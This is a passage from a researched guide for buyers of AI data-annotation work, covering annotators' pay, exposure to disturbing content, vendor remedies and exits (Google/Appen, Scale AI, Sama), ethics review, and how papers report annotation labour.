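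The advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) collected the American survey's 160 responses between April and July 2025. They tested the questionnaire on members of the union, posted it on social media and circulated it through networks of workers. The *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* was open to US adults who had done data work in the tech industry within the past six months. The organisers told participants on the form that the results would support organisations trying to "build worker power". People with a grievance or an interest in unions were probably more likely to answer, and nobody knows how many saw the form and ignored it. The researchers then interviewed 15 volunteers from among the respondents for about an hour each.

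Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their answers on how vendors run the work are as useful to a buyer as those on pay:

- **Targets.** For 69%, the job set an average time per task, and more than half of these people said it was often too short for accurate work. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear.
- **Training.** Some 36% called their training ineffective, and 46% said they received tasks they had not trained for at least several times a week.
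- **Unpaid preparation.** More than half (53%) received nothing for the tests that qualify people for projects, and 26% nothing for training.
- **Suspension.** Almost a third (31%) had experienced a suspension, and 88% of those went unpaid during it.

The report's figures are sometimes inconsistent. For example, it gives the share of independent contractors as both 19% and 23%. The discrepancies are small, but they are a reason to treat all the percentages as approximate. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced that poor conditions were "widespread" in American data work. The survey shows that they occur at many vendors, but a sample of volunteers can't establish how widespread they are.

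Respondents also valued the flexible hours and being able to work from home. About a third reported a disability, and some said they could not manage an ordinary workplace. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a much larger survey, which sorted more than 5,000 people who do data work through platforms by motive into explorers, enthusiasts, supplementers and dependents. A week without tasks may barely matter to an explorer but may leave a dependent unable to pay the rent. A buyer surveying workers should therefore ask how much of their income comes from the work.

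Research outside the United States is harder to quantify. For the GIZ study, the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, interviewed 38 experts for 45 to 60 minutes each and held three online discussions, on Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia. It found participants, including academics, journalists, labour organisers and former content moderators, through published research, recommendations and its own contacts.

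In the discussion on Africa, participants said that layers of subcontracting left workers unsure who was responsible for their wages, complaints or mental health. Annotators often didn't know what their labels were for. Experts on South Asia were more concerned about vendors that misclassify people as contractors. Accounts from Southeast Asia described companies that were secretive and governments that put growth in AI ahead of labour standards.

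The study is a good source of questions to ask a vendor, but it doesn't show how common the problems are, because many participants already campaign on them and the study combines annotators with content moderators. Most of its figures also come from other publications, not from the discussions.

### Disturbing material

A buyer usually knows more about disturbing material than about any other working condition, because it supplies the data or asks annotators to provoke the model. Before the project starts, it can have trained staff rate a random sample of items and then tell annotators what disturbing material to expect and how often. It still can't predict everything, because a model under test may produce something unexpected and recordings from real users may contain almost anything.

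The frequency needs some translation. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, an executive at a crowdwork platform suggested telling people, for example, that their chance of seeing a certain kind of content was 1 in 100. That sounds low, but someone who labels 200 items a day would see two such items on average:

> chance of seeing at least one in a day = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

"On most days" would be a more honest warning.

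#### Whether and how task designers warn people

Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who had designed crowdwork tasks with sensitive content, sixteen in industry and seven in universities. All but one were in the United States. The designers had no common standard for warnings. Some wrote explicit ones, and others listed keywords such as "toxicity" or thought an honest description of the task was enough. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen the worst of the internet, while another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on what was acceptable.

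Few participants faced any check on these decisions. One participant's company reviewed every part of a task before launch, while another's had guidelines but no penalty for ignoring them. Several learned about harm only when workers told them afterwards, and one of these workers said the task had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. Another participant had stopped asking for comments because they believed people exaggerate when invited to complain. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so people who quit because the content upset them never saw it. One designer got around this kind of problem by adding a pop-up form for people who left early.

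Some designers feared that warnings would deter people or influence their answers. One chose not to filter for people willing to see sensitive content, because that designer's study needed participants who would react to it. But another noticed that people wrote shorter and vaguer answers when the warning had been inadequate. These are the designers' impressions, and the research reporting them did not measure data quality. The designers had agreed to discuss responsible AI, so they may have been more careful than most.

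*Worker Discretion Advised*, by much the same team, put possible solutions to 15 designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives. Each person commented on mock-ups of warnings that ranged from general to detailed, in a separate session of about an hour so that workers could speak freely. Workers mostly wanted specific warnings, while many designers worried about losing participants. They also disagreed about the meaning of "sensitive", which one designer took to mean private information about workers. Most participants came through referrals, and all lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU, so the study is weak evidence of what annotators in Nairobi or Manila would prefer.

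There is better evidence on how warnings affect people, although most of it comes from outside paid work. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the results of 12 experiments and found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand without making the material less distressing. A warning by itself is therefore poor protection. It is valuable because it lets people choose whether to view the material, which they can do only if they have a real alternative.

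#### The right to decline

Of the American respondents, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. A majority could opt out or change projects, but 11% believed they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying expected that opting out might leave them with no tasks.

Workers also need to be able to stop partway, since some learn their limits only when they see the material. One designer in *Locating Risk* told workers they could leave at any time without negative consequences, but those who left early received no pay. In the later study, workers asked to be paid for the part they had completed. One designer agreed and said the incomplete data would still be useful.

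The platform executive also suggested letting people choose between one harmful question and five additional harmless ones for the same money, though those who declined the harmful question would have to do more work. Several crowdworkers wanted $30 to $50 an hour for sensitive tasks, when one of them was earning $12.50. Designers were divided, partly because a high premium could tempt vulnerable people to ignore the warning. A buyer can reduce that pressure by also offering harmless work at a decent rate.

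To check whether annotators can freely use their right to decline tasks, the buyer should ask the vendor how many have used it and how much those people earned in the following month. If nobody declines very disturbing work, they may be afraid to refuse it.

#### Exposure limits and changes to the display

Only 1% of the American respondents had a timed limit on sensitive work. Spence and colleagues (2023) surveyed content moderators and found that those with more frequent exposure to distressing material reported more psychological distress. They surveyed people at a single point in time, so their results can't prove that exposure caused the distress. The results also don't identify a safe number of hours, but they support keeping exposure as low as the project allows.

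GIZ recommends rating tasks as low, medium or high risk, then setting daily or weekly limits, breaks and rotation for each level. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, proposed in the American study that nobody stay in such a role for more than a year. A buyer can use annotator codes to count how many high-risk items each person handles in a day, but it won't know about similar work that person does for another client.

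Changing how material is displayed can also help annotators. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) found that showing images in greyscale reduced their emotional impact on reviewers, while a full blur made the work difficult. Muting the sound is another option. These changes are inexpensive but unsuitable when the label depends on colour, detail or speech.

#### Paid psychological support

Among the American respondents, 62% had employers that offered no mental health support. Another 22% could get therapy by video or phone, and 11% had paid time for their wellbeing. When asked what they wanted, 63% chose paid time.

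Workers may avoid support even where it exists. Participants in the GIZ discussion on Southeast Asia said that moderators in Indonesia who took wellness breaks either fell behind on their targets or had to make up the time in unpaid overtime. They also described group counselling there as generic. Grace, a former Sama worker who helped train Meta's AI systems, told Arends that the firm's counsellors had lunch with its top managers. Her distrust of the counsellors may have been mistaken, but they can't do much for workers who don't trust them.

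A buyer should pay for specialists who don't report to the vendor, and lower the work targets of annotators who see them. The buyer needs to know how long annotators wait for an appointment and how many use the service in total, but should never learn who they are. *Locating Risk* notes that most such programmes suit employers with a stable workforce and rarely reach crowdworkers. For a project on a crowdwork platform, the buyer may have to arrange a helpline itself and keep it open after the last task is finished.

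### When the buyer causes the problem

Some of the worst conditions result from the buyer's decisions, and inspecting the vendor won't correct them. Changes to instructions are a common example. A fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that three or four revisions "back to back to back" had wasted hundreds of hours, some of them unpaid. If 400 annotators each needed 15 minutes to read a revision, three revisions in a week would take 300 hours and cost $4,500 at $15 an hour. A buyer that pays for those hours has a reason to collect its changes and issue them once a week.

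If the buyer changes its definition of a good answer on Wednesday, it shouldn't let the vendor reject Tuesday's labels under the new rule. Dated versions of the instructions show which rule applied. A change can also move people into work they don't understand. According to the American study, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they did understand.

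Time targets often come from a pilot. If the buyer sets the target at the median time, half of the pilot's tasks will have taken longer. A target that allows for nine tasks out of ten is more realistic, and a separate rule should cover the slowest tasks, such as a three-hour video in a queue of short clips. Competition for a contract can also put pressure on workers. A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor, recalled the head of Google rating projects telling staff to get their times down "or you won't have a job", because the company had not yet won the project.

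Adversarial testing can produce a particularly unfair target. A former Outlier worker described having two hours to make a model misbehave and earning nothing if it didn't. As the buyer makes its model safer, attempts fail more often, so annotators earn less for the same effort. The buyer should pay for failed attempts too, and can learn from them.

Sudden pauses leave people without income and often without an explanation. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that annotators could see intimate recordings from Meta's smart glasses. Grace told Arends that Meta emptied the queues around midnight on the day the story appeared, and that no more work arrived. She also said that a search for the source of the leak followed, with threats. A buyer may have good reason to stop work at once, for example to protect the people in the recordings, but it can still tell the vendor the same day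 how long the pause is likely to last.

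## When a vendor falls short: correction, pressure and leaving

When a buyer discovers that a vendor has left hours unpaid or punished an annotator for complaining, it is usually better to correct the problem first and decide about the contract later. Cancelling the contract can cost underpaid annotators the rest of their income, and accepting the vendor's apology does not repay them.

### The order of response

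The buyer should first protect the people affected. If the vendor has suspended annotators for complaining, the buyer should ask it to restore their access, or at least to keep paying them, before anyone investigates. If a task is upsetting people, the buyer can pause it and pay for the scheduled hours. Neither step does much harm if the complaint later proves mistaken.

The buyer has to investigate a complaint without exposing whoever made it. Suppose three annotators report that they were not paid for qualifying tests. If the buyer forwards their message, or asks for the records of the only three people who took a test that week, the vendor will know who they are. The buyer should instead request test and payment records for everyone on the project over the past three months, and interview a random sample of them. When a complaint is so specific that any question would identify the person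 who made it, that person should decide whether the buyer raises it with the vendor.

Once the facts are clear, the two companies can agree on a plan with dates. For unpaid reading and waiting time, it might look like this:

| Deadline | What the vendor does | How the buyer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Starts paying for all working time | Asks a few annotators at the end of the week |
| 14 days | Calculates what each person lost | Compares a sample with annotators' own estimates |
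| 30 days | Repays everyone, including people who have left | Reads payment records and contacts former annotators |
| 60 days | Changes the software so that it records the missing time | Runs a timed test |
| 90 days | Reports any new complaints | Repeats the anonymous survey |

If 200 annotators each went unpaid for eight hours a week for 12 weeks at $10 an hour, the vendor owes them $192,000 in back pay. A good remedy clause settles in advance who pays, including for any part of the shortfall the buyer caused. Without one, the buyer may have to contribute first and argue with the vendor afterwards.

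If the vendor misses its deadlines, the buyer can reduce the vendor's income, starting with money that doesn't pay wages. It can hold back part of each invoice or refuse to start new projects. For example, Appen's work for Google in 2023 had a gross margin of 26% after "crowd expenses", mainly the cost of the annotators, according to its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024). A client that withheld 10% of the payments on such a contract would hurt the vendor but leave enough to pay the annotators. If it withheld half, the vendor would have to find some of their wages elsewhere.

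Cutting the volume of work comes after that, because it also cuts annotators' hours, and ending the contract comes last. A buyer shouldn't wait for the plan to end if the vendor threatens witnesses, keeps falsifying records or uses forced labour.

### When the reason is in dispute

Sometimes people agree on what a vendor did but not on why. GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 of Google's raters in August 2025. According to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), workers saw this as an attempt to silence protests over pay and conditions. Google said GlobalLogic was the employer, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware reports two other possible explanations: the project was winding down, and an AI model then in development might have taken over some of the rating.

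Google had already received a public warning in February 2025, when a complaint accused GlobalLogic of illegally suppressing discussion of pay. A task lead named Levario told Fortune (2025) that GlobalLogic had introduced a new policy on its "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. The union said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, should make sure vendors respect workers' legal rights.

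A buyer in Google's position can test the claim of retaliation. Suppose a project has 2,000 raters, 60 of them have joined a pay campaign, and the vendor dismisses 200 people. If campaigning made no difference, about six of the 60 would lose their jobs. If 20 did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, though there might still be an innocent reason, such as the closure of the team where the campaign began. To protect the campaigners, an independent investigator should compare the lists and give the buyer only the totals. The union would supply the campaigners' names, with their consent, and the vendor would supply the list of dismissals.

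No such comparison is public for GlobalLogic. Both the wind-down and the retaliation could be real, because a vendor that needs fewer workers still chooses which ones to keep.

### What gives a buyer influence

Silva found that a single client sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. A vendor can hardly ignore a client of that size. The client depends much less on the vendor, because large developers use several vendors at once and can move work between them. Appen has acknowledged that such customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities". TELUS warns investors that losing a major contract is a serious risk and that clients may push for lower prices. A large client's influence over a vendor can therefore lower annotators' pay as easily as raise it.

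A buyer on a monthly contract can threaten to leave at any time, but the vendor has little reason to spend money on better conditions for a buyer that may soon leave. A two-year contract gives the vendor more reason to invest, but the buyer's threat is weak until renewal approaches. A long contract can provide some of both advantages if the buyer can end it early when the vendor misses the deadlines in a correction plan.

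The third factor is how easily each side can replace the other. Appen supplied about 2,000 of the roughly 16,000 people who rated search results for Google, according to figures in Vice's *Google Cuts Thousands of Workers Improving Search*. Google could move an eighth of the work fairly easily, and Appen had no other client that large. A buyer that needs Finnish-speaking cardiologists, and has found only one vendor that can supply them, would find it harder to switch.

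A university team that buys a single $20,000 batch has almost no influence over a large vendor. The batch would be 0.007% of annual revenue for a company the size of Appen, which took in $273 million in 2023, and such a vendor may decide it would rather lose the client than show its payroll records. The little influence the team has lasts until it makes the final payment. It could also choose a small vendor for which $20,000 matters, or ask the university's purchasing office to raise the problem for every department that uses the vendor. If none of that works, the team can pay the annotators a bonus through the platform and buy elsewhere next time.

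### Google and Appen

The best-documented example of a large client's influence began with a pay campaign. RaterLabs, a subsidiary of Appen whose only known client was Google, employed raters in the United States to judge search results and advertisements. Some earned $10 an hour, below Google's $15 minimum for suppliers' staff. CODE-CWA's *In Response to Worker Demands*, a union account, describes how the raters petitioned the Google executive in charge of search in May 2022 and met RaterLabs' managers that October. When the raters had previously asked about pay, Google and RaterLabs gave contradictory answers about who was responsible.

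Appen held talks with RaterLabs and Google, then announced in December that pay would rise to $14 or $14.50, depending on experience, from 1 January 2023. The union estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 people gained about $10 million in total. Two months later it announced a further rise to $15, which the raters' employer had promised by the end of the year, according to *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested* (Alba, 2023). Raters were still asking for sick leave and basic health insurance. Google said it relied on suppliers to manage pay and benefits.

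On 20 January 2024 Google told Appen that it was ending the contract and that all projects would stop by 19 March, 59 days later. Appen said it had no prior knowledge of the decision. Google had provided $82.8 million of Appen's revenue in 2023, or 30%. Some news reports gave the share as 26%, but that was the gross margin on the Google work. Google told the Guardian that it wanted to improve efficiency and would transfer the work to "new suppliers". Advertisements for search quality raters had appeared online by 26 January, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Terminates Contract With Appen For Search Quality Raters* (2024).

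The decision affected at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada, who received no severance pay, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024). Appen announced annual savings of $13.5 million and the closure of its offices in Toronto and Bellevue, near Seattle, in its *Update on cost management* (2024). Silva reports that at least 100 direct employees lost their jobs and that the number of freelancers affected is unknown.

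Appen recovered fairly well. Its revenue fell 14% in 2024, to $234.3 million, but rose 16% excluding the Google contract, according to Capital Brief. That growth came from other projects and doesn't show that the raters found new work.

The case shows how much power Google had over Appen. The first pay rise in RaterLabs' history came after workers appealed directly to Google and Appen talked to the company. After crowd expenses, Appen had about $21.5 million left from the Google contract in 2023. If Google's price stayed the same and the union's $10 million figure for the rise is annual, the rise used up roughly a third of what would otherwise have been left. Neither company has said whether Google paid more. A year later, Google removed almost a third of Appen's revenue with two months' notice.

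It is unclear from this case why Google left. The timing looks suspicious because the notice came three weeks after the deadline for the $15 rate. But Appen was also financially weak. It lost $20.4 million in 2023, on its own preliminary measure, after a year of heavy cost-cutting, and a client reviewing its vendors might have dropped it anyway. Google's stated reason was "efficiency", which could mean better management or cheaper labour. The best evidence would be Google's internal review and the prices and wages at the new suppliers. If those suppliers paid raters $15 or more, the suspicion would be much weaker.

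Whatever the motive, raters at other vendors could reasonably conclude that a successful pay campaign puts their jobs at risk. To avoid giving that impression, a buyer should explain in some detail why it is leaving and keep the same pay floor at the next vendor.

### The departures from Scale AI

In June 2025 several buyers showed how quickly they can leave a vendor when their own interests are at stake. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, which raised fears that Meta might learn what its rivals were developing. Google, Scale's largest client, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Within days Google was planning to leave and had talked to several of Scale's competitors, according to sources cited in Ada Derana's Reuters report *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Google had accounted for about 17%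 of Scale's revenue in 2024 ($150 million of $870 million, according to Verdict).

OpenAI gave a different account. Its finance chief said just after the deal that the company meant to keep working with Scale, because "we don't want to ice the ecosystem". Days later a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was leaving, but said it had begun winding down the work before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised expertise. The spokesperson added that Scale supplied only a small part of OpenAI's data. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports both statements and that Scale declined to comment. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back.

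A month later Scale cut 14% of its workforce, or 200 employees, and ended work with 500 contractors. In a memo to staff, its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, blamed growing too fast and bureaucracy as well as "shifts in market demand", so the departing clients were probably only part of the cause. A spokesperson told the San Francisco Chronicle (2025) that the employees received severance, with full-time staff paid until mid-September. Scale later told Silva that it remained independent and that there was "no evidence" linking Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

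Neither the reports of Google's plans nor OpenAI's explanation mentioned working conditions, although Scale was already facing a lawsuit over the status of its annotators. These clients found other vendors quickly when they were worried about trade secrets or data quality. A large developer that says it can't leave a vendor over unpaid wages should therefore explain why leaving would be harder in that case.

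### Whether to leave

Leaving a vendor ends the buyer's part in any further harm, though not its responsibility for harm already done. It also shows other vendors that the buyer takes its standards seriously. But annotators may lose income they can't replace, and the buyer loses its influence over how the vendor treats them. In the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% of data workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, so even a short gap between projects could seriously hurt them.

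The strongest evidence that a flawed vendor can still benefit its workers comes from a trial involving Sama, a firm that Fairwork later gave three points out of ten. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, describes how two MIT economists randomly assigned 1,115 young applicants to different offers. Those who received Sama's training and a referral to its delivery centre later earned 37% more a month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. Training without the referral made no difference, so the benefit evidently came from access to the job.

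The trial took place while Sama was hiring, and people left one at a time. But after Meta withdrew in April 2026, Sama gave 1,108 people notice at once. As Vota points out, nobody has measured what happens when so many people with the same skills look for work in the same month.

These results are an argument against leaving suddenly, but they don't justify staying on the same terms. Almost any wage looks acceptable compared with unemployment, and the buyer can usually afford to offer better terms. The official commentary on the UN Guiding Principles gives similar advice. A company with too little influence should try to gain more, for instance by joining with other buyers, and should consider the harm that leaving would do. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. If it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the problem.

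If a vendor pays wages late or uses a badly designed timer, the buyer should normally stay for the length of the correction plan. If the vendor has repaid nobody by the final deadline, another promise is poor evidence that it will. The buyer should then begin an orderly exit, because repeatedly extending the deadline means paying for the harm to continue.

### How to leave

Notice to the vendor isn't the same as notice to annotators. Appen had 59 days, while Sama's workers had six, according to Booth (2026), in *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract*. Sama said that it had tried to persuade its client to keep the work in Nairobi, as Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* reports. A contract can deal with both kinds of notice:

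> If the Buyer ends the Project early, it shall give 60 days' notice and pay for all finished and partly finished work. During the notice period it shall supply the usual volume of work or pay for the missing hours. The Vendor shall tell Annotators within two working days and pass these payments on to them. Neither company shall prevent an Annotator from working for another vendor.

Without the sentence on volume, a buyer could give 60 days' notice and stop sending tasks the same day. The sentence also lets a buyer that has to stop immediately, for example because of a data leak, pay for the notice period instead of supplying work. The cost needn't be prohibitive. At Sama's lowest Kenyan salary of $238 a month, paying all 1,108 people for a month would have cost about $264,000, though many probably earned more.

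Kenyan moderators allege in a lawsuit that Meta ordered the replacement vendor not to hire them and that Sama never issued a redundancy notice, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A buyer leaving a vendor can instead ask the new one to interview the current annotators first. This also benefits the buyer, because many of them already know the instructions. The annotators also need a record of their work to show other employers, and enough time to withdraw their earnings before the old vendor closes their accounts.

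A university team with a single batch can manage most of this by announcing the end date at the start and paying promptly for everything it receives.

Back pay is more urgent if the vendor might not survive the buyer's departure. Time (2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was liquidating and had cited lawsuits as the reason. When a vendor goes into liquidation, annotators with unpaid claims have to compete with its other creditors, unless a court holds the buyer liable as a joint employer. A buyer about to leave a fragile vendor should therefore put final wages and any agreed back pay into a separate account, from which an independent administrator can pay annotators directly.

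## Reporting annotation work in papers and system cards

Readers of a research paper or a new model's system card cannot question the vendor or open its payroll, so they depend on what the buyer chose to report. They need to know who recruited the annotators, through which companies, where the annotators worked, what they earned per hour and whether an ethics board reviewed the project. They also need to know which of these facts the authors checked themselves, because a wage found in payment records is much better evidence than one the vendor quoted.

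Details left out of a paper about its annotation work tend to stay missing, even as other researchers reuse the labels. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found that a third of the papers in its sample that relied on human labels took at least some of them from an outside source. If the original paper didn't report what annotators earned, a team that uses the dataset five years later has little chance of finding out.

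### How often papers give the facts

Geiger and colleagues read 164 papers on machine learning with Twitter data. Of the 74 that had collected new labels, 18 did not identify who produced them. Another 11 used crowdworkers, but none mentioned the workers' pay.

A larger audit, *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), covered three leading conferences on language research from 2015 to 2020 and found 703 papers that used crowdworkers. Only 14 mentioned that an ethics board had reviewed or exempted the work, and 122 (17%) mentioned payment. Some of those 122 gave only the cost of the dataset or declared that pay was fair. The two audits are compatible, because if 17% of such papers mention pay, a random sample of eleven would include no mention of it about one time in eight.

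The most recent figures come from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). NLP is natural language processing, the field that language models come from. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers from major conferences and one journal for terms such as "human evaluation", then had a language model extract 26 kinds of detail from each paper. They counted annotation tasks because a paper can describe several, with different people and pay, and their final dataset has 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers.

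| Detail the paper reports | Tasks in 2018–2021 | Tasks in 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of annotator (crowdworkers, authors, students and so on) | 87% | 92% |
| Total number of annotators | 49% | 68% |
| Instructions detailed enough to reuse | 20% | 40% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
| Country of residence | 12% | 15% |
| Whether annotators were paid or unpaid | 37% | 63% |
| An amount of money | 18% | 32% |

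Reporting on pay has clearly improved, but mostly because more authors now mention pay. Among tasks whose authors said they paid people, the share for which they stated an amount barely changed, from 64% to 66%. This amount could be a rate per question rather than an hourly wage.

The high figure for the kind of annotator is also less informative than it looks, because a paper counts if it mentions "hired assistants", even if it doesn't say who hired them. The study has no category for the vendor's name or for ethics review, so there is no current equivalent of the 14 in 703.

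Authors reported less about annotators' recruitment, pay and training when the annotators rated a model's output than when they built a dataset. The gap is awkward because these ratings often support a paper's main claim that its model is better.

In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist that prompts authors to think about annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no large jump in reporting afterwards. Reporting had improved steadily since 2018, with a slight rise in 2022 and slower improvement after that. The checklist may still have helped by formalising habits that were already spreading, and NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist a year earlier.

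These percentages are approximate. The researchers tested the language model on 41 papers that experts had read closely, and it matched the experts' final answers 80% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other. The keyword search also favoured papers that emphasise their annotation, so the true rates across the field may be lower. If a paper doesn't report pay, that doesn't prove the pay was bad.

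### Why an ethics board may never see the project

American universities send research on people to an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether the research meets ethical standards. The boards apply a federal regulation, the Common Rule, which defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. The definition applies only if the researcher either interacts with the person and then uses or analyses the information, or handles private information that identifies them.

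Much of the argument over whether crowdworkers are human subjects concerns whether the information collected is about them. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) separates information about a person from information that merely comes from them. An annotator who marks the nouns and verbs in a news article supplies information about the article. In an experiment Kaushik ran, some crowdworkers earned $0.15 for each question they wrote, while others earned the same plus another $0.15 whenever a question fooled a model. The researchers compared how the two groups behaved, so the information was about the workers, which made them human subjects.

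On this view, most labelling does not involve human subjects. Researchers sometimes label small datasets themselves, and nobody considers them subjects of their own research. A crowdworker who does the same task is extra labour for the research team. Giving researchers useful information is not enough to make someone a subject, because every laboratory assistant would then be one.

Shmueli and colleagues doubt that the line is so clear. Someone who labels hate speech may reveal their politics, and someone who writes a story may reveal their background. Researchers using Amazon Mechanical Turk can also see how long each person took. The platform's worker codes are linked to accounts with names and bank details, so a team that stores the codes holds identifying information whatever the task.

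Shmueli and colleagues call it a grey area whether crowdwork in machine learning is human-subjects research, and they warn that a blanket rule could put universities at a disadvantage to companies. Kaushik and colleagues overstate this position when they describe the paper as suggesting that all such crowdwork is human-subjects research. Both groups agree that only the board, not the researchers, can grant an exemption.

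Boards also disagree, so the same annotation project could need review at Loyola University and not at Whittier College. Loyola's guidance covers any research that involves interaction with participants and that the researchers will publish. Whittier's guidance says that interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside the definition.

Splitting a project can also avoid review. One team collects labels and releases them under anonymous codes, and a second team then studies the annotators. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of Geva and colleagues, who trained a model on existing datasets to predict which crowdworker had written a text. The teams that collected the data had not studied the workers, and Geva's team had never interacted with them. Neither stage may have required review, although a single team doing both would have needed it. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending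 the rule to researchers who release such data.

A vendor creates a similar gap. A research team that receives only labels and project codes may never have contacted the annotators or learned their names. The vendor has done both, but it is selling a service and would not call its work research. Each can argue that it has no duty to seek ethics review. A review board might disagree because the vendor acts on the team's behalf, so the team has good reason to ask the board before signing the contract. The question rarely arises for companies, because the Common Rule binds only institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it.

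Kaushik and colleagues conclude that employment and workplace safety rules should protect annotators who are not research subjects. This works for employees, but a freelancer on a crowdwork platform may be neither an employee nor a research subject, and so may have neither kind of protection. Ethics approval also doesn't prove that pay was fair, since a board may never have seen what a vendor pays its staff.

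### What NVIDIA's paper tells a reader

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* paper is more open than most, since it names both vendors and prints the guidelines that annotators followed. But its statements rest on very different kinds of knowledge.

| What the paper reports | Basis | What a reader cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five people judged each pair, and the authors kept the three closest verdicts | The authors' own procedure | Very little, because the paper explains the steps |
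| Scale AI and Translated "sourced and managed" the annotators | NVIDIA's dealings with the two vendors | Whether other companies recruited some of them |
| More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part | Probably the vendors' records | Whether each account belonged to one person in the stated country |
| Science annotators had relevant degrees, and coders had worked as software engineers | An entry requirement that the vendor had to apply | Whether everyone met it |
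| Annotators could search the internet but not use language models | The project's rules | Whether people obeyed |
| Scale AI considers skill, project and living costs when it sets pay; Translated's active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage | The vendors' word | What anyone earned per hour, including unpaid time |

The sentences on pay are the weakest. A company can take living costs into account and still pay too little to live on. The minimum-wage promise covers "active" annotators, so a reader would have to know what "active" means and whether it includes someone who waited all week for tasks.

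The paper's agreement figures don't supply the missing information. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and attribute it partly to strict recruitment. But they had already removed outlying verdicts and the pairs on which people disagreed most, which raises the score regardless of who the annotators are.

The paper also shows how easily labels become information about people. It compares how firmly each vendor's annotators judged the chatbot's answers and raises the possibility that Scale AI trained its annotators to judge as they did. This makes the annotators a subject of study along with the answers, so at a university the comparison would be worth taking to the board.

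### A better statement

Suppose a university team buys comparisons of chatbot answers in Swahili. The project and both companies here are invented:

> We paid Northfield Data for 12,000 comparisons of answers to farming questions, made between 2 March and 29 May 2026. Northfield employed 61 annotators in Nairobi, and its subcontractor, Lakeside Annotation, engaged 23 freelancers in Kisumu. Our contract set a floor of $5 for every hour worked. We read the payment records of all 84 people, which showed a median of $5.60 and a minimum of $5.00 per recorded hour. We also ran an anonymous survey, which 52 people answered. The typical respondent reported 22 hours of work for every 20 recorded, so some people had probably earned less than the floor. In June, Northfield paid for the missing time. We confirmed this in its records but could not reach nine people who had left. An independent checker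 invited 30 randomly chosen annotators to a video check; 29 passed and one did not answer two invitations. Northfield told us that annotators could decline tasks without losing work, and that Lakeside's freelancers had written contracts. We did not verify either claim. Our university's ethics board decided that the labelling did not involve human subjects and exempted the survey. It did not assess wages or employment terms.

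A team that relied on payroll alone would have published $5.60 an hour. The survey suggests typical pay was nearer $5.09 before the back pay. The statement also includes the number of people who didn't answer the survey (32) and the number nobody could reach (nine), so readers can judge how far to trust the correction.

The survey needs its own statement on ethics review because its questions about hours and pay collect information about the annotators themselves. A team that checks working conditions carefully may therefore have more to submit to its ethics board than a team that doesn't check them. This gives teams a reason not to check, though an exemption usually takes less time than a full review.

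Detailed reporting can make individual annotators identifiable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce passages from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues on online attacks as an example of comprehensive reporting. Haber's paper describes 14 annotators by nationality, gender, age group and ethnicity, and mentions one Javanese annotator, one Minang and one from the island of Flores. These details can matter for labels on abuse, because background affects what people find offensive, but a colleague could probably work out who is who in such a small team. Facts about pay and recruitment rarely carry that risk, since a median and a minimum are enough to report pay.

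A team that has checked nothing can still write an honest two-sentence statement: "Northfield Data recruited and paid the annotators. We do not know what they earned."

### How companies answer the same questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, each worth one point. To earn the three points that bear directly on annotation, a developer must name its five largest sources of new human-made data, disclose the instructions it gave, and explain how it treats the workers. The last point covers pay, location and labour protections together.

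Seven of the developers submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI). The average total was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Readers can learn little about annotation from these totals, because only one of the 100 points covers everything about how workers are treated. A developer could refuse to disclose anything about that treatment and still score 99. Anthropic, for example, lost that point because it did not disclose what annotators earn.

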